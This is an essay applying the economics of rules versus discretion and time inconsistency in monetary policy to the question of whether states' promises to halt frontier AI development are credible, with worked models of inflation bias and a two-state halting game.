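# Rules versus discretion in monetary policy and the credibility of commitments to halt AI development

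## Rules, discretion and the promise to halt AI development

Economists have long debated "rules versus discretion", or how much freedom a policymaker should have. A policymaker under a rule fixes the policy in advance and may not revise it when the time comes to act, while one with discretion chooses whatever looks best at that moment. The debate developed around central banks, and most of its theory and evidence concerns inflation. Since 1977 economists have had a formal account of why a well-meaning, well-informed policymaker can do worse with discretion than with a rule, and of what is lost by following the rule when circumstances change.

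Anyone who promises to stop developing artificial intelligence if it becomes too dangerous faces the same choice. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. A pause commitment is a promise to halt work on frontier AI if a stated condition arises, and its trigger is the measured condition that sets off the halt. Whoever makes the promise will later have to decide whether to keep it, with new information and perhaps strong reasons to continue. Others must guess what that decision will be, and some will act on their guess. The promise's credibility is the degree to which they expect it to be kept.

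### Central banks, interest rates and expected inflation

A central bank, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States, issues a country's money and steers the short-term interest rate at which banks lend to one another. Other interest rates tend to move with it, so when the central bank raises this rate, mortgages and business loans cost more, households put off purchases, firms put off investment, and total spending slows. Firms that sell less hire fewer people and find it harder to raise their prices. Output and employment usually weaken first, and inflation, the rate at which prices in general rise, falls later. Cutting the rate has the opposite effects.

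Expectations complicate this, because people sign contracts before they know what prices will do. Suppose a union and an employer are negotiating next year's wages, and both expect 5% inflation. The workers need a 5% raise to keep up with prices. The employer can afford it because it expects to charge 5% more, but the raise adds to its costs, which pushes up next year's prices. Landlords and lenders make similar guesses when they set rents and interest payments. Expectations of inflation therefore cause some of the inflation that follows.

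Employment depends on the gap between expected and actual inflation. If a firm and its workers agree to a 5% raise because they expect 5% inflation, and prices instead rise by 8%, wages lose nearly 3% of their buying power. Labour becomes cheaper for the firm, so it hires more workers. If prices rise by only 2%, labour becomes more expensive and the firm employs fewer. A central bank can therefore raise employment for a while by producing more inflation than people expected, and it can bring inflation down with fewer job losses if people believe beforehand that it will do so.

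Henry Simons, the University of Chicago economist who gave the debate its classic early statement, already saw slow-moving prices and wages as central to the problem. Weintraub's *What Type of Monetary Rule?* quotes his view that an economy with flexible enough prices could function under almost any financial system, while one with extreme rigidities would suffer serious disturbances under even the best.

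### The case for rules before 1977

The statement came in Simons's *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936). Dellas and Tavlas, in *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion*, trace the dispute to the group of Chicago economists Simons led, who wanted a rule that would keep the price level stable. Simons wavered between a fixed quantity of money and an instruction to the authorities to hold an index of wholesale prices steady. In either case, he objected that discretion obliges everyone who signs a contract to forecast the behaviour of officials as well as the economy. The Chicago group also valued rules that were simple and that reduced political pressure on the authorities.

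Simons did not think a rule would be enough by itself. He regarded bank credit as highly unstable, and *Control of Finance as a Prerequisite for Successful Monetary Policy* highlights his view that nobody could control the price level without limiting banks' power to create money by lending. A rule about the quantity of money has little effect if private lenders can expand that quantity at will.

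Milton Friedman, also of Chicago, took a different rule to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in 1958. The stock of money should grow by the same percentage every year, in booms and slumps alike. According to *In Old Chicago*, the two men shared the aim of ending the uncertainty that discretion creates and differed over how stable long-run economic relationships are. Friedman had more faith in the long-run link between money and spending, so he could fix the growth of money and let prices follow. (Central banks that later tried money-growth targets found the link less dependable than that.)

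Friedman defended his rule on grounds of ignorance and delay. Officials need time to notice that the economy has turned, more time to agree on a response and carry it out, and then the response itself takes effect after an interval that varies and that nobody can predict well. A stimulus meant for a slump may arrive in the recovery. In an essay of 1953 he worked out how good an official's timing has to be before intervention does more good than harm. Applied to money, the argument starts from the fact that total spending equals the stock of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands. In growth rates,

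y = m + v,

where y is the growth of total spending, m the growth of money and v the growth of velocity. The variance of spending growth, which measures how unsteady it is, is then

σ_y² = σ_m² + σ_v² + 2ρσ_mσ_v.

Here σ_m and σ_v are the standard deviations of money growth and velocity growth, and ρ is the correlation between them. Under constant money growth σ_m is zero, and spending is exactly as unsteady as velocity. Active policy improves on that only if

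ρ < −σ_m / (2σ_v).

A central bank can therefore make spending less stable even if it usually expands money when velocity falls and restrains it when velocity rises. Suppose that money growth and velocity growth both have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and that their correlation ρ is −0.4. The variance of spending growth is then 4 + 4 − 3.2 = 4.8, which is 20% higher than the 4 that would result if the central bank did nothing. If it halves the size of its interventions, the variance drops to 3.4 and the policy helps. Friedman doubted that central banks could meet the condition in practice. Keynesian economists, who favoured active policy, replied that data and understanding were good enough to meet it.

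This case for rules rests on the fact that policymakers make mistakes. It assumes that officials sincerely pursue their stated goals, and it gets weaker as forecasting improves; a central bank that knew everything would not need Friedman's rule. The argument that displaced it, time inconsistency, holds even for a policymaker who makes no mistakes. The plan that is best when a policymaker announces it is no longer best for that policymaker once others have acted on it. Dellas and Tavlas date the rigorous form of this argument to the work of Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977.

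### What a halt would stop

A halt is a stop to the training or use of AI systems above a stated capability, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Proposals for a halt mostly target training, the long computation that produces a model, which for the largest models requires great numbers of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out one of the more detailed schemes. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of floating-point operations, or elementary arithmetic steps, in a training run. People could go on using today's safe applications. The parties would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and inspecting how their owners use them.

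The scheme would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or that would make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is surely harder to police, since a research idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues believed their plan would suffice if governments adopted it immediately. They added that technical progress could make it less effective and that the political will for it did not exist.

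Computing power appeals to drafters as a trigger because inspectors can measure it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide regime to prevent training runs beyond a critical amount of computation, on the ground that this amount is a key determinant of what a model can do. But computation is only a proxy for capability, which is the source of the danger. A trigger that tracks danger more closely has to rely on tests of the finished or partly trained model, and the results of those tests are easier to dispute.

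Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that broad restrictions forgo the benefits of further development, and that most proposals therefore plan for the agreement to end. The parties can thus disagree twice, first over whether it is time to halt development and later over whether it is safe to resume.

### An automatic trigger or a vote

If several states ran a joint AI laboratory, or kept their own laboratories under a common treaty, the founders could write the halt into the charter. They would name the trigger, the test that measures it and the body that carries out the test. Once a model met the condition, work would stop with no further decision by anyone. Economists call this a contingent rule, which fixes in advance different actions for different circumstances. Friedman's rule was cruder, since it prescribed the same action whatever happened.

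The founders could instead leave the matter to a political vote when the evidence comes in. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project that would have an effective monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can) and would avoid locking in major decisions where possible. The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and ran the global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that member states governed Intelsat until its privatisation in 2001, with voting rights that depended on how much each state used the system.

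That arrangement made sense for satellites, but applied to a halt on AI development it would give the most votes to the state that uses the most computing power, and that state is likely to have the most to lose by stopping. A different weighting could fix this, but work would still continue by default until enough members agreed to stop it. An automatic trigger would make stopping the default, and work would resume only when enough members agreed. Finke describes an arrangement that favours stopping even more, in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key.

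The delays Friedman described also count against the vote, since members must notice the danger, agree about it and act while capabilities are still rising. But his emphasis on ignorance favors the vote. The laboratory's founders know less about future systems than their successors will, so a trigger they write today may be set off by something harmless or miss a danger nobody thought to list.

A hypothetical case shows how the two charters would work. The trigger is met when a model, tested under agreed conditions, completes without help an AI research project that would take a skilled team a month. A model in the leading state's laboratory passes. The scientists there read through its work and doubt the result, because they suspect that the model had met very similar problems in training. Their doubt is sincere and may well be correct. A six-month halt would also be expensive for their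 country and reduce its lead. A rival state has held its own training below the treaty limit for two years because it expected the leader to stop at this point. The rival's inspectors can check whether the leader's chips are running, but not whether the scientists' doubt is sincere.

If the charter calls for a vote, the leading state can argue and vote against the halt, and perhaps win, without breaking the treaty. The rival cannot tell whether the leading state's doubts are honest or just convenient. An automatic trigger would force the leading state either to stop for a reason it does not believe or to break the treaty openly. The rival can foresee all of this before signing, so how much restraint it offers will depend on which charter is proposed.

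So a binding trigger might win the rival's trust, but it would force a pointless halt whenever the scientists turn out to be right. Monetary economics may help determine how large this benefit and this harm are, and under what conditions. Central banks have also tried a middle course, constrained discretion, in which they choose freely within published limits and must explain their choices. It is much less clear whether a rival state would trust such a promise than whether a bond market would.

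### The position in December 2026

Nothing like either charter was in force in early December 2026. AI companies had voluntarily delayed some training and some releases during the year. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the whole process. There is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of the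 four layers includes a condition under which a company must stop training. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

Binding rules on a halt were still only proposals. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress, though Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new group, Irreplaceable, had begun a campaign to halt all frontier development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. The strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also allow the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency halting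 orders. This is discretion in the economist's sense, because an official would decide at the time. International rules were less advanced. The United States and China had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the dialogue's aims as including an exchange of testing practices and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety, and Trump opposed any global rules that might constrain AI.

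## Why the best promise is not kept: the time-inconsistency model

The rival state in the hypothetical case above needs to know whether the leader will keep its promise once doing so requires a large sacrifice. Economists already had a theory of such promises. Kydland and Prescott (1977) introduced it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with examples unrelated to money, the simplest of which concerns houses on a flood plain.

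Suppose that society would be better off if nobody built on a flood plain, but that once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them, even though dams and levees are expensive. The government announces that it will never build any. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else and the government would have nothing to protect. But people can foresee that the government will want to protect the houses once the plain is full of them. So they build there, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees. This happens without any official making a mistake. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the levees.

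Patents raise the same problem. Once a firm has invented something, the efficient policy is to cancel its patent and let everyone use the invention, because the research is already done. But if a government did this, there would soon be few new inventions. Kydland and Prescott observed that hardly anyone would take such a policy seriously, and that economists instead compare rules, asking how long a patent should last given the incentive to invent and the cost of a temporary monopoly. The government would gain by binding itself to be more generous to inventors than it will later want to be, whereas in the flood-plain case it would gain by binding itself to be harsher.

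A little notation shows what the examples have in common. Let x₁ be what people do in a first period, p₂ the policy in a second period, and S the welfare of society. Officials who choose p₂ when the second period arrives take x₁ as given, since it has already happened. Officials who planned in advance would also count the term

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (dS/dx₁),

which is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on welfare. Choosing the best policy period by period gives the best overall result only if one of these two effects is zero. Short-sightedness has nothing to do with it. The officials may weigh the entire future correctly, but the effect they leave out lies in the past.

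Before 1977, advocates of rules struggled to explain why a rule would be better than discretion, since a policymaker with discretion could simply adopt any good policy that a rule prescribed. The economist Stanley Fischer called this the "apparent dominance of discretion". Friedman's reply was that policymakers know too little to use discretion well. The flood plain example provides another reply, because a government that is free to build levees cannot make people believe that it won't.

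### The temptation to surprise

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, developed Kydland and Prescott's monetary example into what became the standard account. They wrote it in terms of unemployment. The same argument in terms of output begins with

y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ) + e.

Here y is output (in Friedman's formula it was the growth of spending), ȳ is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they signed their contracts. The number a measures how much extra output each point of surprise inflation brings. The shock e stands for everything else that moves output, such as a bad harvest or a boom in exports; it averages zero and has variance s². The central bank wants to minimise the loss

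L = ½[π² + w(y − ȳ − k)²].

The policymaker dislikes inflation above or below zero and output that differs from a target set k above its normal level. The weight w measures how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation.

The result depends on k being positive. Barro and Gordon justify this assumption on the grounds that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so an economy left to itself produces less than would be best for the people in it. Their policymaker has the same aims as the public and no interest in power or re-election. The order of events also matters. People form their expectations and sign contracts before the shock arrives, and the central bank then observes the shock and chooses inflation.

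Suppose a = w = 1 and k = 2, output is measured in per cent of its normal level, and there is no shock. The central bank has promised zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, output stays at its normal level and the loss is ½[0 + 4] = 2. If it produces 1% inflation instead, output rises by 1% and the loss falls to ½[1 + 1] = 1, so the bank will break its promise. People can work this out too, so they would not have expected zero inflation to begin with. Suppose they expect 1%. The bank's best choice is then 1.5%, which is still more than they expected. Only when they expect 2% does the bank choose what they expect, because slightly higher inflation would then add as much to the loss as the extra output would take away. Output is then at its normal level and the loss is ½[4 + 4] = 4, twice what it would be if people expected zero inflation and the bank kept its promise.

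To find the general result, put the first equation into the second:

L = ½[π² + w(a(π − πᵉ) + e − k)²].

The central bank takes πᵉ and e as given. Setting the derivative with respect to π equal to zero gives

π + wa[a(π − πᵉ) + e − k] = 0,

and therefore

π = [wa²πᵉ + wa(k − e)] / (1 + wa²).

People understand all this, so their expectation is right on average. The average of π is πᵉ and the average of e is zero, which leaves

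πᵉ(1 + wa²) = wa²πᵉ + wak, so that πᵉ = wak.

This is the inflation bias, the extra inflation that discretion produces with no lasting gain in output or jobs. With the shock included, inflation and output are

π = wak − [wa/(1 + wa²)]e and y = ȳ + e/(1 + wa²).

The target k has raised inflation and has disappeared from output altogether.

The central bank also cannot improve matters by delivering zero inflation for a year. If people expect 2% inflation and the bank delivers none, output falls 2% below normal, 4% short of the target, and the loss is ½[0 + 16] = 8 instead of 4. The bank therefore keeps producing 2% inflation even though everyone would prefer zero. Barro and Gordon compared advising such a bank to keep prices stable with advising a firm to make more output from the same inputs.

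The bias grows with each of w, a and k. In Barro and Gordon's version it also grows with the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that prevails when inflation turns out as expected, because they assume that the gap between this rate and the policymaker's target widens as the rate rises. They also showed that a government can be tempted to create surprise inflation for reasons other than raising output. Surprise inflation reduces the real value of government debt, so it works as a tax on lenders who can no longer avoid it. Lenders foresee this too, so inflation is again higher, with no systematic surprise. A government can remove this temptation by indexing its bonds to inflation, though indexing may also make inflation less painful and so weaken one reason to avoid it.

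### What a fixed rule costs

Discretion creates an inflation bias, but it also lets the central bank respond to shocks. When e is negative, the bank can support output with a little extra inflation, and when e is positive, it can restrain output. A binding rule of zero inflation removes the bias but also prevents these responses, so every shock affects output in full.

A contingent rule can do better than either. Since people know the rule, it cannot surprise them on average and cannot raise average output, so there is no point in having it produce inflation on average. It can still prescribe the same response to shocks as discretion:

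π = −[wa/(1 + wa²)]e.

Substituting each policy into the loss and taking averages gives the expected losses:

- discretion: ½[w(1 + wa²)k² + ws²/(1 + wa²)]
- zero inflation: ½w(k² + s²)
- contingent rule: ½[wk² + ws²/(1 + wa²)]

With a = w = 1 and k = 2, the numbers are as follows.

| Variance of shocks (s²) | Discretion | Zero inflation | Contingent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
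| 16 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Discretion always costs 2 more than the contingent rule, because the bias is the same in calm and turbulent times. The extra cost of the zero-inflation rule is s²/4, so it grows with the shocks. The fixed rule beats discretion if

k² + s² < (1 + wa²)k² + s²/(1 + wa²).

Collecting the terms in s² on the left gives s²·wa²/(1 + wa²) < wa²k², or

s² < (1 + wa²)k².

In the example, the two policies do equally well at s² = 8, where the standard deviation of the shocks is about 2.8% of output. The central bank should commit to the fixed rule if shocks are smaller than that and keep its discretion if they are larger. A larger a or w makes the bank better at cushioning shocks but increases the temptation by more, so the fixed rule is better over a wider range of shock sizes.

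In this comparison, the central bank sees the shock before it chooses inflation. In Barro and Gordon's model it chooses before seeing the shock, with the same information as everyone else, so it has nothing to respond to and the zero-inflation rule always does better. The argument for discretion therefore requires the bank to learn something useful after other people have committed themselves.

### Why the contingent rule is hard to use

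The contingent rule gives the best result in every row of the table, but the central bank is still tempted to break it. Once people expect zero inflation on average, a central bank free to ignore the rule would choose inflation one percentage point higher than the rule prescribes, whatever the shock. Something outside the bank must therefore enforce the rule.

People also have to be able to check the shock. Suppose e is zero but the central bank claims it is −2. The rule then allows 1% inflation, which is exactly the surprise the bank would like to create. If nobody else can observe e, people will discount such claims and expect more inflation, and the contingent rule will lose the credibility that made it better than discretion. A zero-inflation rule avoids this problem because anyone can see whether inflation is zero.

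Someone also has to write the rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the distinction to the flood plain, where the simplest rule would be no flood relief under any circumstances. A contingent rule might allow relief after a flood worse than any on record, but whoever writes it would have to decide in advance which record counts, who measures the water and what happens if the climate changes. In the inflation model, the rule's writers need to know a and w and describe every shock the rule covers.

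Even if a government could bind itself perfectly, the best plan would have problems. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, study a version of the model in which current inflation depends on the inflation people expect next. The plan that is best on the day the government adopts it allows some inflation and extra output at first and promises less of both later. A government that planned afresh in a later year would choose another burst of inflation, so the original plan arbitrarily favours the day it was adopted. The plan also depends on the model of the economy that officials held that day, and every such model eventually gets revised. Brendon and Ellison see no easy compromise at that point between drawing up a new plan, which may look like breaking a promise, and keeping the old one, which means following a policy that officials know to be wrong.

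Kydland and Prescott accepted a less ambitious rule for similar reasons. They wanted rules simple enough for everyone to notice a departure, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, among other things, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Presumably many contracts signed under the old expectations would have expired by then, and a change announced two years ahead would not be much of a surprise.

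### Could central bankers just decline?

Many central bankers do not think this model describes them. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that economists should not presume that a central bank without a binding rule will produce the bias. The average inflation it creates need not depend on how strongly it responds to booms and slumps, so it can respond to shocks and keep average inflation where it should be. In terms of the table, such a central bank voluntarily follows the contingent rule, and its loss is 3 instead of 5 when s² is 4.

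Alan Blinder, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, made a similar argument from experience. According to *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?* (Chappell and McGregor, 2003), he thought that officials who understand they cannot keep unemployment below its natural rate will not try to.

Understanding alone isn't enough, though. An official may know that inflation brings no lasting jobs, but wages and expectations are already fixed at each meeting, so surprise inflation would still raise output. If the official wants output above normal and considers only the current period, the model's conclusion follows. Restraint may be worthwhile if people remember broken promises, which is a matter of repeated play. Otherwise, the official can avoid the bias only by aiming for normal output, which means k = 0. The bias wak then vanishes, and discretion achieves exactly what the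 contingent rule does. The condition s² < (1 + wa²)k² can never hold in this case, so a fixed rule only does harm.

The disagreement is therefore largely about k, and about whether the public can tell what k is. McCallum and Blinder describe a central bank that has given up trying to do better than normal. That plausibly describes many central banks today, but a bank that was still trying would make the same promises. Even giving up might not be enough to remove the inflation bias. Chappell and McGregor cite a result by Alex Cukierman in which officials aim for exactly the natural rate and a bias still appears. The officials are uncertain about the state of the economy and mind too much unemployment more than too little, so they err on the side of inflation.

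### Temptation or error in the 1970s

American inflation drifted upwards from the early 1960s to the early 1980s and then came down, so if the bias was ever important in the United States, it should show in this period. The main rival explanation is that policymakers made honest mistakes. Thomas Mayer, whose work Chappell and McGregor summarise, found that the Fed's forecasts in the 1970s put inflation too low and unemployment too high, which made expansion look safer and more necessary than it was. Athanasios Orphanides argued that officials followed a policy that would look sensible today but misjudged the natural rate of unemployment. Such errors are a standing problem for any formula that relies on the gap between output and its normal level. Bradford DeLong and John Taylor emphasised the mistaken belief, held by many economists in the 1960s, that a country could lower unemployment by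 accepting higher inflation. The Fed learned from the failure of that experiment.

Chappell and McGregor looked for an answer in the detailed records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's monetary policy, from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chairman. Much of what they found resembles the model. In 1975 the president of the Boston Fed, Frank Morris, told the committee that even 5% growth was too slow to defend before Congress or the public. In 1977 Burns was reluctant to slow the growth of money because people would think the Fed was obstructing a new president. Members spoke of inflation already built into labour contracts as something they had to accept at each meeting. By 1978 Lawrence Roos of the St. Louis Fed was comparing the committee to an alcoholic who takes "a little drink this time" and means to reform later.

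These quotations count against the idea that the committee simply did not know what it was doing. Chappell and McGregor add that the committee should have noticed its mistakes as inflation rose, yet it kept interest rates low while repeatedly overshooting its own targets for money. But they had collected the passages while reading the records for another project, and they acknowledge that their method is selective and cannot rigorously test one explanation against another. DeLong found no sign in the Fed's deliberations that worries about broken or disbelieved promises had shaped policy. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied that such critics were looking for the wrong thing. Officials caught in the bias would be putting off disinflation for fear of a recession, not plotting surprises, like the bank in the example that sticks to 2% because zero would give it a loss of 8 instead of 4.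 The records contain plenty of evidence of this fear, although officials who had merely misjudged the economy might fear a recession too.

The model shows why the two explanations are so hard to separate. If a central bank wants only normal output but overestimates it by 2%, it will aim 2% too high and make the same choices as a bank that knows the true level and has k = 2. We cannot tell the two banks apart from inflation figures alone, even though better statistics would correct only the first bank's policy.

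Ireland (1998), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation*, tested the Barro-Gordon model on quarterly American data from 1960 to 1997. He allowed the natural rate of unemployment to drift and the central bank to miss its intended inflation rate. In the model, a higher natural rate should bring higher inflation. Inflation and unemployment could therefore each wander without returning to a fixed average, but some combination of the two should stay stable. Ireland found that it did, both in the full period and in the data since 1970.

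The theory did badly in the short-run test. It imposes ten restrictions on how inflation and unemployment move from quarter to quarter. The test statistic was 275, and any value above 29.6 rejects the restrictions at the 0.1% level. The main problem was that when inflation departed from the level implied by unemployment, it stayed away far longer than the theory allows. Ireland thought it unreasonable to expect three simple equations to capture such detail. That is fair, but the case for the theory then depends on the long-run result, which rests largely on one long rise and one long fall in each series. Inflation and unemployment would also have risen together if officials were slow to notice that the natural rate was rising, as Orphanides believed.

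The predicted effect is also too small. In Ireland's data, each additional percentage point of unemployment goes with about 0.17 points of inflation per quarter, or roughly 0.7 points a year. Chappell and McGregor quote an estimate that the natural rate rose from 4.7% in the mid-1960s to 5.4% in the mid-1970s. Together these figures account for about half a percentage point of extra annual inflation, but actual inflation rose by several points. The theory can explain the rest only if something else also changed. Chappell and McGregor suggest that President Nixon's determination to avoid a slump before the 1972 election made the Fed less averse to inflation, and that politicians' target for unemployment fell further below the natural rate. This is possible, but they admit that explanations based on changing preferences are hard to refute.

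Ireland concluded from his long-run result that, if the theory was right, inflation was low in the 1990s because good luck had lowered the natural rate. High inflation would return with bad luck unless the Fed could commit itself more credibly. DeLong and Taylor instead expected the lesson of the 1970s to last. *Time-Consistency Problem and the Behavior of US Inflation from 1970 to 2008* (Nonejad, 2013) gives them some support. It imposes the theory's restrictions on a longer run of data and identifies two major regimes in the Fed's policy, which suggests that the Fed's behaviour changed as well as its luck.

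## What changes when the promise is to halt AI development

Economists debating the Fed of the 1970s have decades of inflation figures to draw on. Binding promises to halt AI development have no such record, so judging one depends more on theory, which economists developed for a different kind of promise. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| | Monetary policy | A halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | A central bank | State A, the leader in frontier AI |
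| Who forms expectations | Workers, employers and lenders | State B, A's rival |
| What they do beforehand | Sign contracts | Hold back their own training, or race |
| The promise | Low inflation | A halt when a model meets the trigger |
| What arrives later | A shock to output | Evidence of how dangerous the model is |
| The temptation | Extra output from surprise inflation | The income and the lead that come from continuing |
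| The price of discretion | Inflation bias | B races |

The order of events is the part of the monetary policy argument that applies most directly to a promise to halt AI development. By the time a model in State A meets the trigger for a halt, State B may already have held back for two years. A will then take B's restraint as given, just as a government deciding whether to build flood defences takes the houses already on the flood plain as given.

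The analogy with monetary policy is weaker for the party making the promise. A central bank sets its own interest rate, but a government that promises a halt has to make its companies stop. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) examines this domestic relationship, with a regulator that cannot commit to future rules and a developer that may stop early or continue longer to influence them. The only scheme that satisfies the paper's conditions is a speed limit that adapts as development proceeds. A government may therefore be able to manage its own developers without committing to future rules. However, the analysis does not include a rival state, and a limit that keeps adapting may leave a rival unsure what the limit will be.

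### A model with two states

The following model is an original illustration, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic. State B first chooses to hold back or race. State A then learns how much it would gain by halting, and either halts or continues. The table gives B's payoffs relative to the case where both race.

| | A halts | A continues |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back | b = 6 | −l = −9 |
| B races | t = 3 | 0 |

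B gains b if both sides stop, because the world is safer and B has not fallen further behind. It gains t if it races while A halts. If it holds back alone it loses l. Let q be the chance, in B's estimation, that A will halt. Holding back is worth qb − (1 − q)l on average and racing is worth qt, so B holds back only if

qb − (1 − q)l ≥ qt, which means q ≥ l/(b − t + l).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 9/(6 − 3 + 9) = 0.75, so B will halt only if it thinks A is at least 75% likely to halt. If t exceeds b, B does better by racing even when it is certain that A will halt. In that case, no promise by A is enough to make B halt, and something must bind B as well.

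When a model meets the trigger, the benefit to A of halting is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. The temptation to continue is worth 4. Under discretion, A halts whenever the benefit is above 4, which happens 60% of the time. B can work this out, and since 0.6 is below 0.75, B races. A therefore gets no restraint from B, even though A would probably have halted.

A strict rule makes A halt every time, so B holds back. The rule also forces A to halt when the benefit is less than 4. On average a halt under the rule brings 5 and costs 4, a net gain of 1.0. Under discretion A halts in 60% of cases, the average benefit in those cases is 7, and the net gain is 0.6 × (7 − 4) = 1.8. The rule therefore costs A 0.8 in lost flexibility, and it pays if B's restraint is worth more than 0.8 to A. (A rule with an exception for the mildest cases would cost less, as long as A could not stretch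 the exception.)

If the temptation were only 2, A would halt 80% of the time by choice, and B would hold back without any rule. A strict rule would leave A 0.2 worse off with no benefit in return. A would then be like McCallum's and Blinder's central banker, who has little wish to break the promise and loses by being bound.

### Can any promise be enough?

For B, the main question is whether b is larger than t, meaning that B would rather join a halt than exploit one. Published models give different answers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the cost of a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning safely. If both states put that cost high enough, each pauses whatever the other does, so neither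 needs a promise.

At lower costs, the outcome depends on how far apart the two states are and how much the winner gains. In a region that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each state would pause if it were sure that the other would. This is the case where b is larger than t and B's estimate of q decides the outcome. In Preemption, which is most likely when the states are nearly level, both race because each fears the other's advantage more than it fears catastrophe. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, and even a promise that the leader kept perfectly would not stop it.

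Roussel and colleagues thought in May 2026 that the room for a moratorium was still limited but growing, because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which seem a weak guide to what a government would do if it were ahead in AI development.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each country would exploit a halt. In the baseline example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Compared with both racing, a country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause (b), gains 2.2 from secretly advancing (t) and loses 0.4 from waiting while the other advances (l). Trust alone would not sustain the agreement, so it needs monitoring and a threat to restart.

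One input is enough to reverse this. In Gan's formula the country that advances alone gets

(1 − p₁) × 5 − 0.8,

where p₁ is the risk of catastrophe when only one country advances, 5 is the value of surviving in full control, and 0.8 is the cost of development. Gan sets p₁ at 20%, which gives 3.2. If p₁ were above 34%, the payoff would be below 2.5, and a country that trusted its rival would prefer to pause. Gan presents the payoffs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. So the disagreement with Roussel and colleagues comes down largely to how dangerous a secret project would be to the country running it, and how much that country would value control. Neither paper can settle that.

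In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what is known to be safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the risk is low enough and restrain themselves when it is high enough. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a credible promise matters most when AI is moderately dangerous, or at least when governments believe it is.

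### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Wage-setters want only to forecast inflation correctly and are not trying to exploit the central bank. State B, by contrast, gains 3 in the two-state model by racing while A halts, so it has a reason to encourage A's promise, make one of its own and then break it. A must also form expectations about B, and either state may suspect that the other is pretending to doubt its word to get better terms.

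B's loss from holding back alone also depends on what A would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them. If they are very confident that it would gain such an advantage and want to use it this way, a credible commitment looks difficult and might take technical breakthroughs. In the case the paper considers more realistic, they are only worried, and reassurance could be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. In the two-state model, reassurance would lower l. If l fell from 9 to 4, the bar would fall to 4/7, or about 0.57. A's 60% would then be enough for B to hold back, even without a rule about halting.

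It is also much harder to check whether A is complying, because inflation figures are public and A's training runs are not. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, firms observe each other's capabilities. Adding a delay during which a firm's newest systems stay hidden makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Verification could shorten this delay between states, but B would have trouble judging A's promise even if it could see everything. People can compare a central bank's promises with its results year after year, whereas a trigger for halting AI development might be met only once. If A halts on that occasion, B still cannot tell whether A was 60% likely to do so or certain to.

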